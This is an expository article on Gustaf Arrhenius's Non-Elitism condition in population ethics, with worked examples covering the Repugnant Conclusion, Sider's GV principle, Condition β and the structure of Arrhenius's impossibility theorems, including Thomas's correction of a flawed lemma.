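# Arrhenius's Non-Elitism Condition and the Elitist Conclusion in Population Ethics

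## Ranking populations, and the egalitarian conditions that came before Non-Elitism

Non-Elitism is a condition in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with comparing outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Under this condition, gains to enough of the worst-off people can always make up for a slight loss to one of the best-off. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2000) proposed it in his doctoral dissertation, *Future Generations*, as one of several requirements on any acceptable ranking of populations, and proved that no ranking meets them all. He already had a different egalitarian requirement, Inequality Aversion, but he saw a plausible objection to it and introduced Non-Elitism to avoid that objection.

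### Populations, welfare and impossibility theorems

A population is a finite set of lives. A population axiology is a ranking of all possible populations, including those of different sizes, by how good they are. The ranking relation is "at least as good as", and Arrhenius assumes that it is transitive: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R. He does not assume that it compares every pair, so two populations may be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other.

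Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Hedonists say it is pleasure and the absence of pain, desire theorists say it is the fulfilment of desires, and others say it is made up of several goods, such as friendship and knowledge. The general argument does not depend on which of these theories is right. Arrhenius means the welfare of a whole life, so a life can have low welfare because it is short, even if most of its days are pleasant.

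*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) defines a welfare level as a set containing all the lives that are equally good for the people who live them. On the account preferred in the dissertation, a life has neutral welfare if it is exactly as good for the person as a life with nothing good or bad in it. Better lives have positive welfare, or are "worth living", and worse lives have negative welfare. Which lives are neutral depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist may count a life of a few happy days as worth living when someone who judges welfare by a list of objective goods would not.

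Most of the principles below carry the clause "other things being equal", which stipulates that the two populations being compared are equally good in every respect apart from welfare. Those respects might include rights, cultural diversity or what people deserve. The clause does not hold fixed the number of people, who they are or how long they live, since the effect of such differences is part of what population ethics investigates.

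An adequacy condition is a requirement that any acceptable population axiology is supposed to meet. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* gives two simple examples: one future is better than another if everyone is better off in it, and it is better to create happy people than unhappy ones. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no axiology satisfies every condition on some list. Anyone who accepts the proof has to give up a condition or one of the background assumptions, such as transitivity. The harder the conditions are to deny, the more serious this problem is, which is why so much of Arrhenius's work consists in replacing conditions with ones that critics will find harder to reject.

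### The Repugnant Conclusion

The best-known test for a population axiology, from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, is whether it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Parfit thought this conclusion unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* reproduces his original wording.

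Total Utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total welfare, directly implies the Repugnant Conclusion. A population of n people at a high welfare level h has a total of nh, and a population of m people at a low positive level l has a total of ml, which is larger whenever m exceeds nh/l. If very good lives have a welfare of 90 and lives barely worth living have a welfare of 1, then any population of more than 900 billion of the latter is better than ten billion of the former. The proof also requires that there be no upper limit on the size of a possible population, a premise Arrhenius believed nobody had formally noticed before.

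Ranking populations by average welfare avoids the conclusion, but it implies that a population of one person is better than a population of any size with very high welfare, as long as that one person is slightly better off.

Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* treats the opposition to it as resting only on an intuition, which several distorting influences may have shaped. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö suggests that even privileged people today have lives barely worth living, so a world of such lives would not be terrible. Arrhenius replies, convincingly, that this would show only that the present world is worse than people think. The Repugnant Conclusion compares very high welfare with very low welfare, and how well people live now does not affect that comparison.

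### The Mere Addition Paradox in numbers

Rejecting Total Utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox leads towards it by steps that many non-utilitarians would accept, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, reduced the argument to two principles. Three populations illustrate it, with 90 standing for very high welfare and 1 and 2 for very low positive welfare.

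| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 90 | 9,000 | 90 |
| A+ | the same 100 people at 90, and 10,000 others at 1 | 19,000 | about 1.9 |
| Z | 10,100 people at 2 | 20,200 | 2 |

The move from A to A+ leaves the original hundred exactly as they were and adds 10,000 people whose lives are worth living. It is hard to see how their existence could make things worse, and the Mere Addition Principle puts that judgement in general form: adding people with positive welfare, without affecting anyone else, does not make a population worse. (If some populations are incomparable, "not worse" is too weak for the argument, which needs A+ to be at least as good as A.)

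From A+ to Z, each of the hundred loses 88 units, 8,800 in all, while each of the 10,000 gains one. Total welfare rises by 1,200, average welfare also rises, and inequality disappears. The judgement that Z is better rests on a principle that Arrhenius (2000), following Ng, calls the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*. Under this principle, a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size that has lower average, and therefore lower total, welfare.

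By transitivity, Z is better than A. The same construction works for any starting population with very high welfare, provided the added group is large enough, so the two principles together imply the Repugnant Conclusion. Ng concluded that the Repugnant Conclusion is compelling and that impartial comparisons should be based on total welfare.

Those who cannot accept Ng's view have two obvious ways to avoid the paradox. Many have taken the first and dropped the Mere Addition Principle. Parfit, for one, told Arrhenius that he doubted it where the added people are much worse off than the rest. But this option is harder to defend than it looks. In the version of the paradox in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022), the original people also become better off when the others are added. The hundred might rise from 90 to 91, for example. Those who take this option must then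 claim that a change that benefits everyone already there, and adds only lives worth living, is still not an improvement.

Fewer philosophers have taken the second exit, which is to rank A+ above Z. It means preferring the population with lower total welfare, lower average welfare and greater inequality. Ng called his egalitarian principle "extremely compelling", and the American philosopher Theodore Sider devised a ranking but declined to endorse it because it favoured unequal distributions. Parfit was less sure, and suggested that the principle might fail if the good things in the equal population's lives were of much poorer quality.

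### Griffin's discontinuity

In 1986 the philosopher James Griffin proposed a more systematic way out, which is close to Parfit's worry. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that a single scale measures both lives at 90 and lives at 1, so that enough lives at 1 must have a higher total than any number of lives at 90. Griffin denied this of some goods. He thought that fifty years with deep personal relations, an appreciation of beauty and something accomplished outrank any number of years with just enough simple pleasure to keep going. He called this a discontinuity in value, where "enough of A outranks any amount of B", and suggested that it might carry over from years in a life to lives in a population. A certain number of people at a high level might then be better than any number whose lives are barely worth living.

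The British philosopher Roger Crisp reads Griffin's claim as a lexical view, on which enough lives at a high level outrank any number at a low level, and sums of welfare decide all other comparisons. Arrhenius thinks Griffin was making a claim about measurement, that lives can be ranked but no scale makes it meaningful to add the welfare of very good lives to that of very poor ones.

On this second reading, the egalitarian step of the paradox fails. Suppose that only the order of the lives is meaningful. The best lives could then just as well be assigned 900, with the others staying at 2 and 1. This preserves the order, but A+ now has a total of 100,000 against 20,200 for Z, and the comparison of averages reverses too. Since the facts don't favour either numbering, there is no truth about which population has the higher total, and the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle does not apply. Griffin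 can therefore rank A above Z and accept the addition of the 10,000 without violating the principle. Arrhenius finds nothing illegitimate in this move.

Discontinuity has its own difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports from later work by Arrhenius. Days can be arranged in a sequence from excellent to drab, with each differing from the next by something as small as a pin-prick. If some number of the excellent days is better than any number of the drab ones, then somewhere in the sequence there are two kinds of day that differ only marginally, yet some number of the better kind is better than any number of the worse kind. Someone who believes in discontinuity may accept this.

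### Inequality Aversion

To show that Griffin had not escaped, Arrhenius needed an egalitarian condition that doesn't mention totals or averages, and his dissertation provides one, the Inequality Aversion Condition. For any three welfare levels (high, middle and low) and any population at the high level, there is some larger population at the low level such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups lived at the middle level instead. Enough worst-off people can therefore always justify levelling, however much the best-off lose and however little the worst-off gain.

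The condition uses only the relation "has at least as high welfare as". Griffin keeps this relation, without which he could hardly rank lives at all. Even a crude rule satisfies the condition, such as preferring equality at any level above that of the worst-off whenever they make up at least 99.99 per cent of a population. With a hundred best-off people, this rule takes effect once there are 999,900 worst-off people. Maximax, which ranks populations solely by the welfare of their best-off members, violates the condition because no number of worst-off people is enough to outweigh a loss to the best-off.

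Where welfare can be summed, Inequality Aversion adds nothing to the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Moving n people down from level a to level b lowers the total by n(a − b), and moving m people up from c to b raises it by m(b − c). The equal population therefore has the higher total when m exceeds n(a − b)/(b − c), and the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle then ranks it as better. In the example the threshold is 8,800 people, so 10,000 is enough. Inequality Aversion requires only that some number be enough, without a formula for calculating it.

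The paradox returns with this condition, even without adding up welfare. Suppose, with Griffin, that A is better than any population of people with very low welfare. The numbers 90, 2 and 1 here show only the order of welfare levels. By Inequality Aversion, some number of people at 1 can be added to the hundred people at 90 in A such that a population of the same total size with everyone at 2 would be at least as good as the mixed population. By the stronger form of the Mere Addition Principle, the mixed population is at least as good as A. Transitivity then makes the population at 2 at least as good as A, which contradicts the starting assumption because lives at 2 have very low welfare.

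The result also does not depend on the Mere Addition Principle. In *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, Arrhenius (1999) had already proved a theorem from a nearly identical condition, Minimal Inequality Aversion, with less disputed conditions replacing mere addition. He meant it partly as a reply to the proposal that limits on measurement dissolve Parfit's paradox.

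### The pin-prick objection

Because Inequality Aversion covers any three levels, the middle one may be only slightly above the lowest. Arrhenius himself states the objection this raises. In his example, a life at level 1 differs from a life at level 2 only in that the person at level 1 feels one mildly painful pin-prick in the right thumb on their fifth birthday. If there are enough such people, Inequality Aversion implies that sparing each of them the prick makes up for bringing the hundred down from excellent lives to lives barely worth living. One may reasonably reply that a single mild prick is morally insignificant, and that no number of such gains can make up for a great loss to anyone. On that view, A+ is either better than Z or incomparable with it, and the paradox is blocked in both cases.

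Part of the resistance may come from the words "gain" and "loss", which suggest taking something from people who already have it. Someone who believes in strict property rights will object to that whatever the numbers. But the two populations may be alternative futures containing entirely different people, in which case nobody takes anything from anybody. The clause about other things being equal also excludes violations of rights. The pin-prick remains troubling even when "gain" and "loss" are not read as taking.

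Arrhenius replies that some increase for the worst-off, which we can call a significant increase, must be large enough to compensate for the loss to the best-off. If the people in Z are significantly better off than the 10,000 in A+, the egalitarian step holds and the paradox returns. His opponent can accept Inequality Aversion for significant increases only, and add that a significant increase always lifts a person out of the range of very low welfare. The lives in Z would then be better than barely worth living, so one could rank Z above A without accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

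Arrhenius offers a counterexample to that last claim. A child has an incurable disease that will kill them before the age of ten. The disease does not affect daily life until the final month, and the death is fairly painless, but the life is so short that its lifetime welfare is very low. A medicine would delay the disease by a couple of years. The child's life would still be very short and its welfare very low, but nobody would call two more years of childhood insignificant. Z could contain a vast number of such lives, each a couple of years longer than in A+. Arrhenius finds it hard to deny that extending all of them could balance a greater loss to each of a much smaller number of people at the top.

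The example counts against the restricted version of Inequality Aversion, because a single significant increase within the range of very low welfare is enough to revive the paradox, and two extra years of life are a good candidate. Someone who holds that nothing at the bottom can compensate for the loss of the best lives will still refuse the trade, and Arrhenius claims only to be sceptical of this escape. But the unrestricted condition covers every gain, even avoiding a pin-prick, and the example does not show that sparing people a moment of mild pain could ever add up to as much as the child's two years. A person can therefore favour giving the medicine to the children and still refuse to level everyone down to prevent pin-pricks.

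To support the condition in full, Arrhenius needed a premise that someone moved by the pin-prick objection could accept. That objection is to imposing great losses on a few people for the sake of tiny gains to many. It does not apply when a single best-off person loses slightly and each of the worst-off gains, possibly by as much as that person loses or more.

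## What Non-Elitism says and what it rules out

Suppose one person has a welfare of 100 and some others have 50. If everyone had 99 instead, the best-off person would lose one unit and each of the others would gain 49. According to Non-Elitism, the equal outcome is at least as good if there are enough people at 50. That number may be very large, but it must not depend on who else exists, as long as their welfare is between 50 and 100, inclusive.

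### The wording

Arrhenius states the condition for any three welfare levels of which the top one is only slightly higher than the middle one. The exact version of 2011 removes the vague word "slightly". There Arrhenius numbers the levels so that none lies between one whole number and the next, and "slightly higher" becomes "one level higher". With simpler letters, the condition is this:

For any welfare levels a and c, where a − 1 is higher than c, there is a number n (at least 1) such that a background population X plus n + 1 people at a − 1 is at least as good as X plus one person at a and n people at c, other things being equal. The same n must work for every X whose members all have welfare from c to a.

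In the example, a is 100 and c is 50. The background population is everyone whose welfare is the same in both outcomes. The condition is plausible only if neighbouring welfare levels are close together. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* (2016), the philosopher Teruji Thomas compared the gap between them to the welfare someone gets from a gram of chocolate.

The levels a and c need not be high. The "best-off" person may have a poor life, or even one with negative welfare, if the others are worse off. The exact version requires only that the worst-off rise by at least one level. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* describes their gain as at least as great as the best-off person's loss. That is slightly narrower than the condition, because the steps between levels may differ in size, such as a headache for one and a pin-prick for another.

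Non-Elitism requires only that some number of gainers be enough to make up for one person's loss. A theory satisfies it even if a billion people must each gain 49 units to make up for one person's loss of one unit. A theory can therefore heavily favour the best-off and still satisfy the condition.

A theory may not let the required number grow without limit as the background changes. Ranking populations by the welfare of the median person violates Non-Elitism for this reason. For any particular group of bystanders, the equal outcome is better if enough people rise from 50 to 99, but no single number is enough for every group. Suppose 1,000 people would rise from 50 and there are 1,000 bystanders at 100. With the best-off person, that makes 2,001 people, and the median person has 100 in the unequal outcome and 99 in the equal one, so the unequal outcome ranks higher. The same happens with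 any other number of people at 50 if there are equally many bystanders at 100.

The limit on the background ensures that the person who loses is among the best-off in the whole population and that those who gain are among the worst-off. General Non-Elitism drops this limit, so the bystanders may include people at 200 or people in agony, and the person who loses may be somewhere in the middle. Thomas describes the idea as the claim that one person's slight gain is never "categorically more important" than the gains of people who are worse off. Dropping the limit seems to make the condition only slightly less plausible. The presence of people at 200 might be a reason to care more about the person at 100, who is far behind them, but the people at 50 are even further behind.

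### Denying the condition

Denying Non-Elitism means holding that, for some levels a and c, however many worst-off people there are, there is some background population with which the equal outcome is not at least as good as the unequal one. The equal outcome could be worse, or the two could be incomparable. The Elitist Conclusion is the stronger claim that the unequal outcome is better, so that a slight gain for the best-off can outweigh larger losses for any number of worse-off people.

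A principle from the philosopher Christoph Fehige, which Arrhenius discusses in another connection, can be extended into a theory that violates Non-Elitism without implying the Elitist Conclusion. On this principle, one population is at least as good as another of the same size if their members can be paired one-to-one so that everyone in the first is at least as well off as their partner in the second. Suppose we add that populations are comparable only when such a pairing exists. The equal outcome is then not at least as good as the unequal one, because it has one fewer person at 100. Nor is the unequal outcome at least as good as the equal one, because its people at 50 would be paired with people who are better off. The two outcomes are therefore incomparable however many people are at 50.

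Arrhenius argues that rejecting the condition amounts to saying that, in some cases, only the welfare of the best-off matters. This is a fair charge against the Elitist Conclusion, but not against the pairing theory, on which the welfare of the people at 50 prevents the unequal outcome from being better.

There is a second, less important gap between denying Non-Elitism and accepting the Elitist Conclusion. A person could deny Non-Elitism only for welfare levels so close together that each worst-off person gains no more than the best-off person loses. This would not commit them to letting a slight gain outweigh larger losses.

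### Sider's principle GV

A ranking that does imply the Elitist Conclusion is Sider's principle GV, the one he declined to endorse. It orders the people with positive welfare from the best-off down and multiplies each person's welfare by successive powers of a number k between 0 and 1:

GV = u₁ + k·u₂ + k²·u₃ + …

(People with negative welfare are ranked separately, starting with the worst-off.) GV is attractive because it seems to avoid the Mere Addition Paradox. If k is 0.9, the weights of any number of people sum to less than 10, so any number of lives at 1 are worth less than a single life at 90. Adding a life with positive welfare still always increases the total value, so GV also satisfies the Mere Addition Principle.

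If we add 58 bystanders at 99 to the example, the best-off person has a weight of 1 and the bystanders' weights run from 0.9 down to 0.9⁵⁸. The weights of the people at 50 start at 0.9⁵⁹, or about 0.002, and sum to less than 10 × 0.9⁵⁹ however many people there are. Raising all these people to 99 therefore adds less than 49 × 10 × 0.9⁵⁹, which is about 0.98. Lowering the best-off person from 100 to 99 subtracts 1. So according to GV, one more unit for the best-off person outweighs a loss of 49 units each for any number of people.

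The number of bystanders makes all the difference:

| Bystanders at 99 | Upper limit on the value of raising everyone at 50 to 99 | Fewest people at 50 for whom the equal outcome is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 441 | 1 |
| 40 | 6.52 | 2 |
| 50 | 2.27 | 6 |
| 57 | 1.09 | 24 |
| 58 | 0.98 | no number is enough |

Without bystanders, GV favours equality even when there is only one person at 50. Non-Elitism therefore has to cover background populations, or this example would not count against GV. With a higher k, GV still fails, but only when there are more bystanders. When k is 0.99, it takes 845 bystanders at 99.

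Arrhenius's own case against GV uses a different principle, Non-Anti-Egalitarianism. His simplest example has two people, with k at 0.9. If both are at 50, the value is 95. If one is at 69 and the other at 30, the value is 96, even though total welfare is lower and unequally shared. This result is awkward for GV, but it does not violate Non-Elitism, because a gain of 19 is not slight and only one person loses. Another of his examples comes closer to a violation. One person is slightly better off than a large middle group, a third group is far below, and GV can rank this arrangement above equality at the middle group's level. The 58 bystanders are such a middle group, and the calculation above also shows that enlarging the bottom group need not change the ranking.

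### Which other theories pass

Maximax, which counts only the best-off, clearly violates Non-Elitism. If no bystander is at 100, maximax ranks the unequal outcome as better no matter how many people are at 50.

Total Utilitarianism satisfies the condition once the worst-off people's combined gain at least equals the one person's loss. In the example, a single person at 50 is enough. Average Utilitarianism gives the same answer because both outcomes contain the same number of people. Critical-Level Utilitarianism, a theory from the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, subtracts a fixed amount from each person's welfare before summing. It also gives the same answer because the total subtracted is the same in both outcomes.

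Ng's theory X′, like GV, reduces the value of additional people to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. But X′ multiplies average welfare by a factor that depends only on how many people there are, so it agrees with Total Utilitarianism whenever two populations are the same size. It therefore satisfies Non-Elitism, which shows that reducing the value of extra lives does not by itself make a theory elitist. GV violates the condition because its reduction depends on a person's rank.

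Maximin, which ranks populations by the welfare of the worst-off, also satisfies the condition, but it gives the worst-off too much weight. Arrhenius compares two populations. In the first, which is very large, everyone has a blissful life except one person, who is in terrible pain. In the second, everyone is in terrible pain, but slightly less than that person. Maximin ranks the second population higher.

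Arrhenius excludes theories of this kind with a companion condition, General Non-Extreme Priority. Suppose we can either raise one person's welfare by one level or give n other people very high welfare instead of very low positive welfare. Under this condition, there is some n for which benefiting the n people is at least as good, whatever the rest of the population is like. In the exact version, n may depend on the one person's welfare level but not on the rest of the population. Thomas points out that some of Arrhenius's informal statements let n depend on both, and that the proofs then fail.

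| Theory | Non-Elitism | General Non-Extreme Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Total, Average and Critical-Level Utilitarianism | satisfied | satisfied |
| Ng's X′ | satisfied | satisfied |
| Maximin | satisfied | violated |
| Maximax | violated | satisfied |
| Sider's GV | violated | violated |

GV violates the companion condition because it gives a lone person with negative welfare a weight of 1, while the weights of the n people shrink as very well-off bystanders are added. With enough bystanders, lowering the n people from excellent lives to poor ones counts for less than slightly raising that one person's welfare.

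General Non-Extreme Priority is the more contestable of the two conditions. Given transitivity, it implies that a population containing some terrible lives can, if enough of its other lives are excellent, be at least as good as one of the same size in which every life is slightly positive. Arrhenius is not sure this is counterintuitive, and notes that people tolerate more extreme trade-offs, such as the extra road deaths that come with a higher speed limit. The philosopher Simon Knutsson rejects the idea that higher positive welfare for some can counterbalance negative welfare for someone else. Partly for that reason, he concludes that none of Arrhenius's theorems is a problem for views like his. His objection does not apply to Non-Elitism, because under that condition the worst-off always gain.

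### Incomparability and imprecision

The pairing theory leaves too many comparisons unsettled to attract many defenders, but Parfit had a more plausible reason for thinking that some outcomes can't be precisely compared. He suggested that, as geniuses, Einstein and Bach may have been "imprecisely equally as great". This relation is not transitive. Einstein and Mozart might be imprecisely equal, and Mozart and Bohr too, although Einstein was greater than Bohr. The imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts.

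Parfit at first thought that outcomes are imprecisely comparable when they contain different numbers of people. This does not affect Non-Elitism, which compares populations of the same size. In 2016, after criticism from Arrhenius, he instead attributed imprecision to conflicts between values, especially between the quality of the best things in people's lives and the quantity of welfare. In his example, the best lives fall from 101 to 99 while the other people rise to 99. Parfit conceded that it seems implausible that such a slight loss of quality could prevent the equal outcome from being better, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe. The same reasoning could be used against Non-Elitism. If the two outcomes are only imprecisely equal, the condition is false and the Elitist Conclusion does not follow.

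*Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* replies in part that Non-Elitism, unlike Inequality Aversion, never weighs a few great losses against a vast number of tiny gains, a trade-off that is one likely source of imprecision. This point does not answer Parfit, because the conflict he describes concerns the kinds of goods at stake and could arise however small the loss.

Arrhenius therefore also argues that the conflict need not arise. The worst-off may gain more of the best things than the best-off person loses, or everyone may have the same best things in both outcomes, with pain causing all the differences in welfare. He describes a life that is splendid for sixty years and then full of horrible suffering for twenty. It contains the best things, yet its lifetime welfare may be very low.

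These cases show that some comparisons involve no conflict. But Non-Elitism covers every pair of levels, so an opponent needs only one exception. A possible exception is a case where the best-off person would lose a little of something fine and the others would gain only comfort. Here the clause about other things being equal helps Arrhenius. He reads Parfit as holding that the quality of the best things adds value to an outcome beyond its contribution to anyone's welfare. If so, outcomes that differ in quality are not equal in other respects, and the condition does not apply to them. If quality matters only through welfare, it is not a separate value that could conflict with welfare. An opponent could still say that the welfare level of the best-off has a value of its own, which conflicts with total welfare and equality. But giving that level special importance is a large part of what makes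 elitism objectionable.

His other reply is that even if one best-off person's slight loss and one worst-off person's gain were only imprecisely comparable, the imprecision should end at some point as more people gain. Otherwise it would be "greedy", the philosopher John Broome's term for incomparability that spreads far beyond its intuitive limits. This is persuasive as an appeal to intuition, but it is not much of an independent argument, because the claim that the imprecision must end at some number is very close to Non-Elitism itself. It also supports slightly less than he needs, since it shows at most that for each background population some number of gainers is enough, whereas the condition requires one number that is enough for all of them. To close that gap, one has to add that people whose welfare is the same either way should not affect how many gainers are needed, at least beyond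 some limit.

A follower of Parfit could adopt a weaker condition, on which the equal outcome is not worse when enough people gain. This still rules out the Elitist Conclusion, but "not worse than" is not transitive. In Parfit's example, being a doctor might be no worse for you than being a writer, and being a slightly less successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, although it is clearly worse than being the more successful writer. A series of changes, none of them for the worse, can therefore lead to a worse outcome. Arrhenius's theorems link many small changes together, which requires each outcome to be at least as good as the one before.

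## How Non-Elitism drives the impossibility theorems

Arrhenius's earliest theorems don't use Non-Elitism. His 1999 paper relies on Minimal Inequality Aversion, and his 2000 theorem in *Economics and Philosophy* uses the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle. Non-Elitism first appears in his dissertation of the same year, where he proved four theorems about the ranking of populations and put the one with the most compelling conditions last. The third theorem uses Non-Sadism, which says that adding lives worth living is never worse than adding lives with negative welfare. Some critics had objected to this condition, and the fourth theorem needs only a weaker version of it. In exchange, the fourth theorem replaces Inequality Aversion with Non-Elitism, which is logically stronger but which Arrhenius finds at least as convincing.

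He later added two more theorems. Thomas sets out all six and the conditions each one uses:

| Theorem | First version | Egalitarian trade-off condition | What the conditions lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2000 | none | Repugnant Conclusion |
| 2 | 2000 | Inequality Aversion | Repugnant Conclusion |
| 3 | 2000 | Inequality Aversion | Repugnant Conclusion with a background population |
| 4 | 2000 | Non-Elitism | Repugnant Conclusion with a background population |
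| 5 | 2003 | General Non-Elitism | Very Repugnant Conclusion |
| 6 | 2009, revised 2011 | Non-Elitism | Very Repugnant Conclusion with a background population |

The numbering comes from *Population Ethics*, a book Arrhenius has been preparing for many years. In 2011 he cited it as an Oxford University Press book of that year, but in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* he still described it as forthcoming. It appears to be unpublished. The Institute for Futures Studies' web page *Gustaf Arrhenius*, which lists his articles up to 2025, includes a summary of the book but no published edition. In that summary, *Précis Population Ethics* (2017), Arrhenius argues that the theorems are a problem for any moral theory on which welfare matters when all else is equal, not just for utilitarianism.

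### Condition β

The theorems rely on a principle about great losses to many people. Non-Elitism covers only a one-level loss to one person, so Arrhenius derives the broader principle by applying the condition repeatedly.

Suppose ten gainers are always enough to make up for a one-level loss. We want to lower one person from level 4 to level 2 and make up for the loss by raising people from level 1.

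| | People at 4 | People at 3 | People at 2 | People at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| After one trade | 0 | 11 | 0 | 110 |
| After eleven more trades | 0 | 0 | 121 | 0 |

First the best-off person drops to 3 and ten people rise from 1 to 3. Each of the eleven people now at 3 then drops to 2, and each drop requires another ten people to rise from 1 to 2, which makes 110. The whole change therefore requires 10 + 110 = 120 people who start at 1, or 11² − 1. By Non-Elitism, each trade leads to a population at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the last population is at least as good as the first. Overall, the best-off person has lost two levels and everyone else has gained at most one.

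If k gainers are enough to compensate for each one-level loss, bringing m people down by d levels takes m((k + 1)^d − 1) gainers. With k at 10, bringing a hundred people down from level 90 to level 2 takes about 4 × 10⁹³. The proof allows any finite number of gainers, however large. The value of k can vary from level to level, but the number of steps must be finite.

During the first trade, the 110 people still at level 1 are unaffected, so they belong to the background population. If the number of gainers needed could grow with the background, adding people for the later trades might increase the number needed for the first, and there might be no final number. Non-Elitism prevents this by requiring a single number of gainers that is enough for every permitted background.

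Arrhenius calls the result Condition β. It is Inequality Aversion with bystanders added: the same number of worst-off people must be enough whoever else exists, provided that the bystanders' welfare is no lower than the lowest of the three levels and at most one level above the middle one. (In the example, a bystander at 4 would be better off than the people at 3 who lose in the later trades, so Non-Elitism would not cover those trades.)

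### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Philosophers who accept the Repugnant Conclusion can dismiss a theorem that relies on avoiding it, so Arrhenius looked for a conclusion that even they might reject. According to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, for any population with very high welfare and any number of lives with very negative welfare, there is a better population that consists of those terrible lives and others barely worth living. For example, Total Utilitarianism ranks a population of one billion people with welfare −100 and more than a trillion with welfare 1 above a population of ten billion with welfare 90. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering could accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

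The fifth theorem derives the Very Repugnant Conclusion using Dominance Addition, the principle that making everyone in a population better off and adding lives worth living does not make the population worse. The proof levels down the excellent lives in a population that also contains people in agony. Because these people are worse off than the ones who gain, the ordinary Non-Elitism Condition does not apply, and the proof needs General Non-Elitism instead.

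Dominance Addition is still close to the disputed Mere Addition Principle. The sixth theorem avoids it, and Arrhenius presented this theorem in 2011 as resting on weaker and more compelling conditions than any other he knew of. No population axiology, it states, satisfies all five of these:

- Egalitarian Dominance: a perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
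- General Non-Extreme Priority: raising enough people from very low to very high welfare is at least as good as a one-level gain for one person.
- Non-Elitism.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of lives worth living is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: for any background population, there are some excellent lives and some terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

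### The proof

The proof compares five populations in a cycle. The figures below are illustrative, since the numbers in the proof come from the conditions.

| Population | Members | Why it is at least as good as the next | A theory that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,100 at 90, and 10 at −100 | General Non-Extreme Priority | Maximin |
| Q | 100 at 90, and 1,010 at 3 | Weak Quality Addition | Total Utilitarianism |
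| R | 101,100 at 3 | Egalitarian Dominance (R is better) | none of these |
| S | 98,100 at 2, and 3,000 at 1 | Condition β, from Non-Elitism | Maximax |
| T | 1,100 at 90, and 100,000 at 1 | Weak Non-Sadism (the next is P again) | Average Utilitarianism |

P has a thousand more people at 90 than Q, and this makes up for its ten terrible lives. Q and R share 1,010 people at 3. Q also has a hundred excellent lives and R also has 100,090 poor ones, so Q is at least as good as R if quality matters in the way the condition requires. R is better than S because R is equal and everyone in it is better off.

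Non-Elitism enters the proof only through Condition β, which is needed to compare S with T. In S, 1,100 people have welfare level 2 instead of the 90 they have in T, and 97,000 have level 2 instead of 1. The remaining 3,000 have level 1 in both populations. Inequality Aversion alone is not enough here because of these background people. The proof needs enough poor lives to compare Q with R, which may be more than the levelling requires.

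Finally, T and P share 1,100 excellent lives. T adds 100,000 lives worth living to them and P adds ten terrible ones, so T is at least as good as P. By transitivity, P is then better than itself, which is impossible.

Better measurement of welfare would not avoid Arrhenius's impossibility theorem, which holds even if we can measure everyone's welfare on a single scale with a zero point. Arrhenius contrasts it with the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining individual preferences, where the usual remedy is to allow comparisons of welfare between people. Arrhenius's theorem already assumes such comparisons.

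### Thomas's correction

In 2016, Thomas pointed out a mistake in the published proof. The mistake affects only the comparison of Q with R. Weak Quality Addition does not directly justify that comparison, because the condition compares excellent lives with poor lives accompanied by terrible ones, and R contains no terrible lives. Arrhenius uses a lemma (Lemma 1.3 in the 2011 paper) to remove the terrible lives.

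The lemma begins with a background population X. Weak Quality Addition gives a number of excellent lives and a number of terrible ones for X. General Non-Extreme Priority then gives a further group of excellent lives, large enough to make up for the terrible ones. Arrhenius next applies Weak Quality Addition to a larger background, X plus the further group, but keeps the numbers he chose for X alone. Those numbers may not work for the larger background, because the condition allows them to vary with the background. Starting again from the larger background does not solve the problem, because it may require more terrible lives, which require a larger further group, which changes the background again.

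Thomas's repair reverses the order. He first uses the premises of the fourth theorem to find a background to which it is better to add enough poor lives than any given number of excellent ones. He then uses General Non-Extreme Priority to bring in the terrible lives. This step enlarges the background by an amount that depends on how many terrible lives there are and how bad they are. He can therefore prove that for any such group of terrible lives there is some background with the repugnant result, but not, as Arrhenius had intended, that a single background works for all of them. To get an impossibility theorem from this, we have to strengthen Weak Quality Addition so that the same terrible lives work for every background.

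Thomas thinks his conclusion is not much less repugnant than the original, though he admits that the difference is hard to understand. That seems right. If it is appalling that adding a million terrible lives and a mass of drab ones could be better than adding any number of excellent lives, it hardly helps that two million terrible lives would need a different background. The original theorem may still be true, since Thomas gives no ranking that satisfies all five conditions. The fourth theorem is unaffected because its quality condition doesn't mention terrible lives, so the comparison of Q with R follows from it directly. The mistake matters mainly to people who would accept a repugnant conclusion only if it didn't involve terrible lives.

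### Giving up transitivity

Each comparison in the circle may seem right on its own, and a contradiction arises only when transitivity links them. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have suggested that such paradoxes show that "better than" is not transitive. If so, one can keep all five conditions. Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than". Arrhenius is inclined to agree, but he also has a reply that doesn't depend on that claim.

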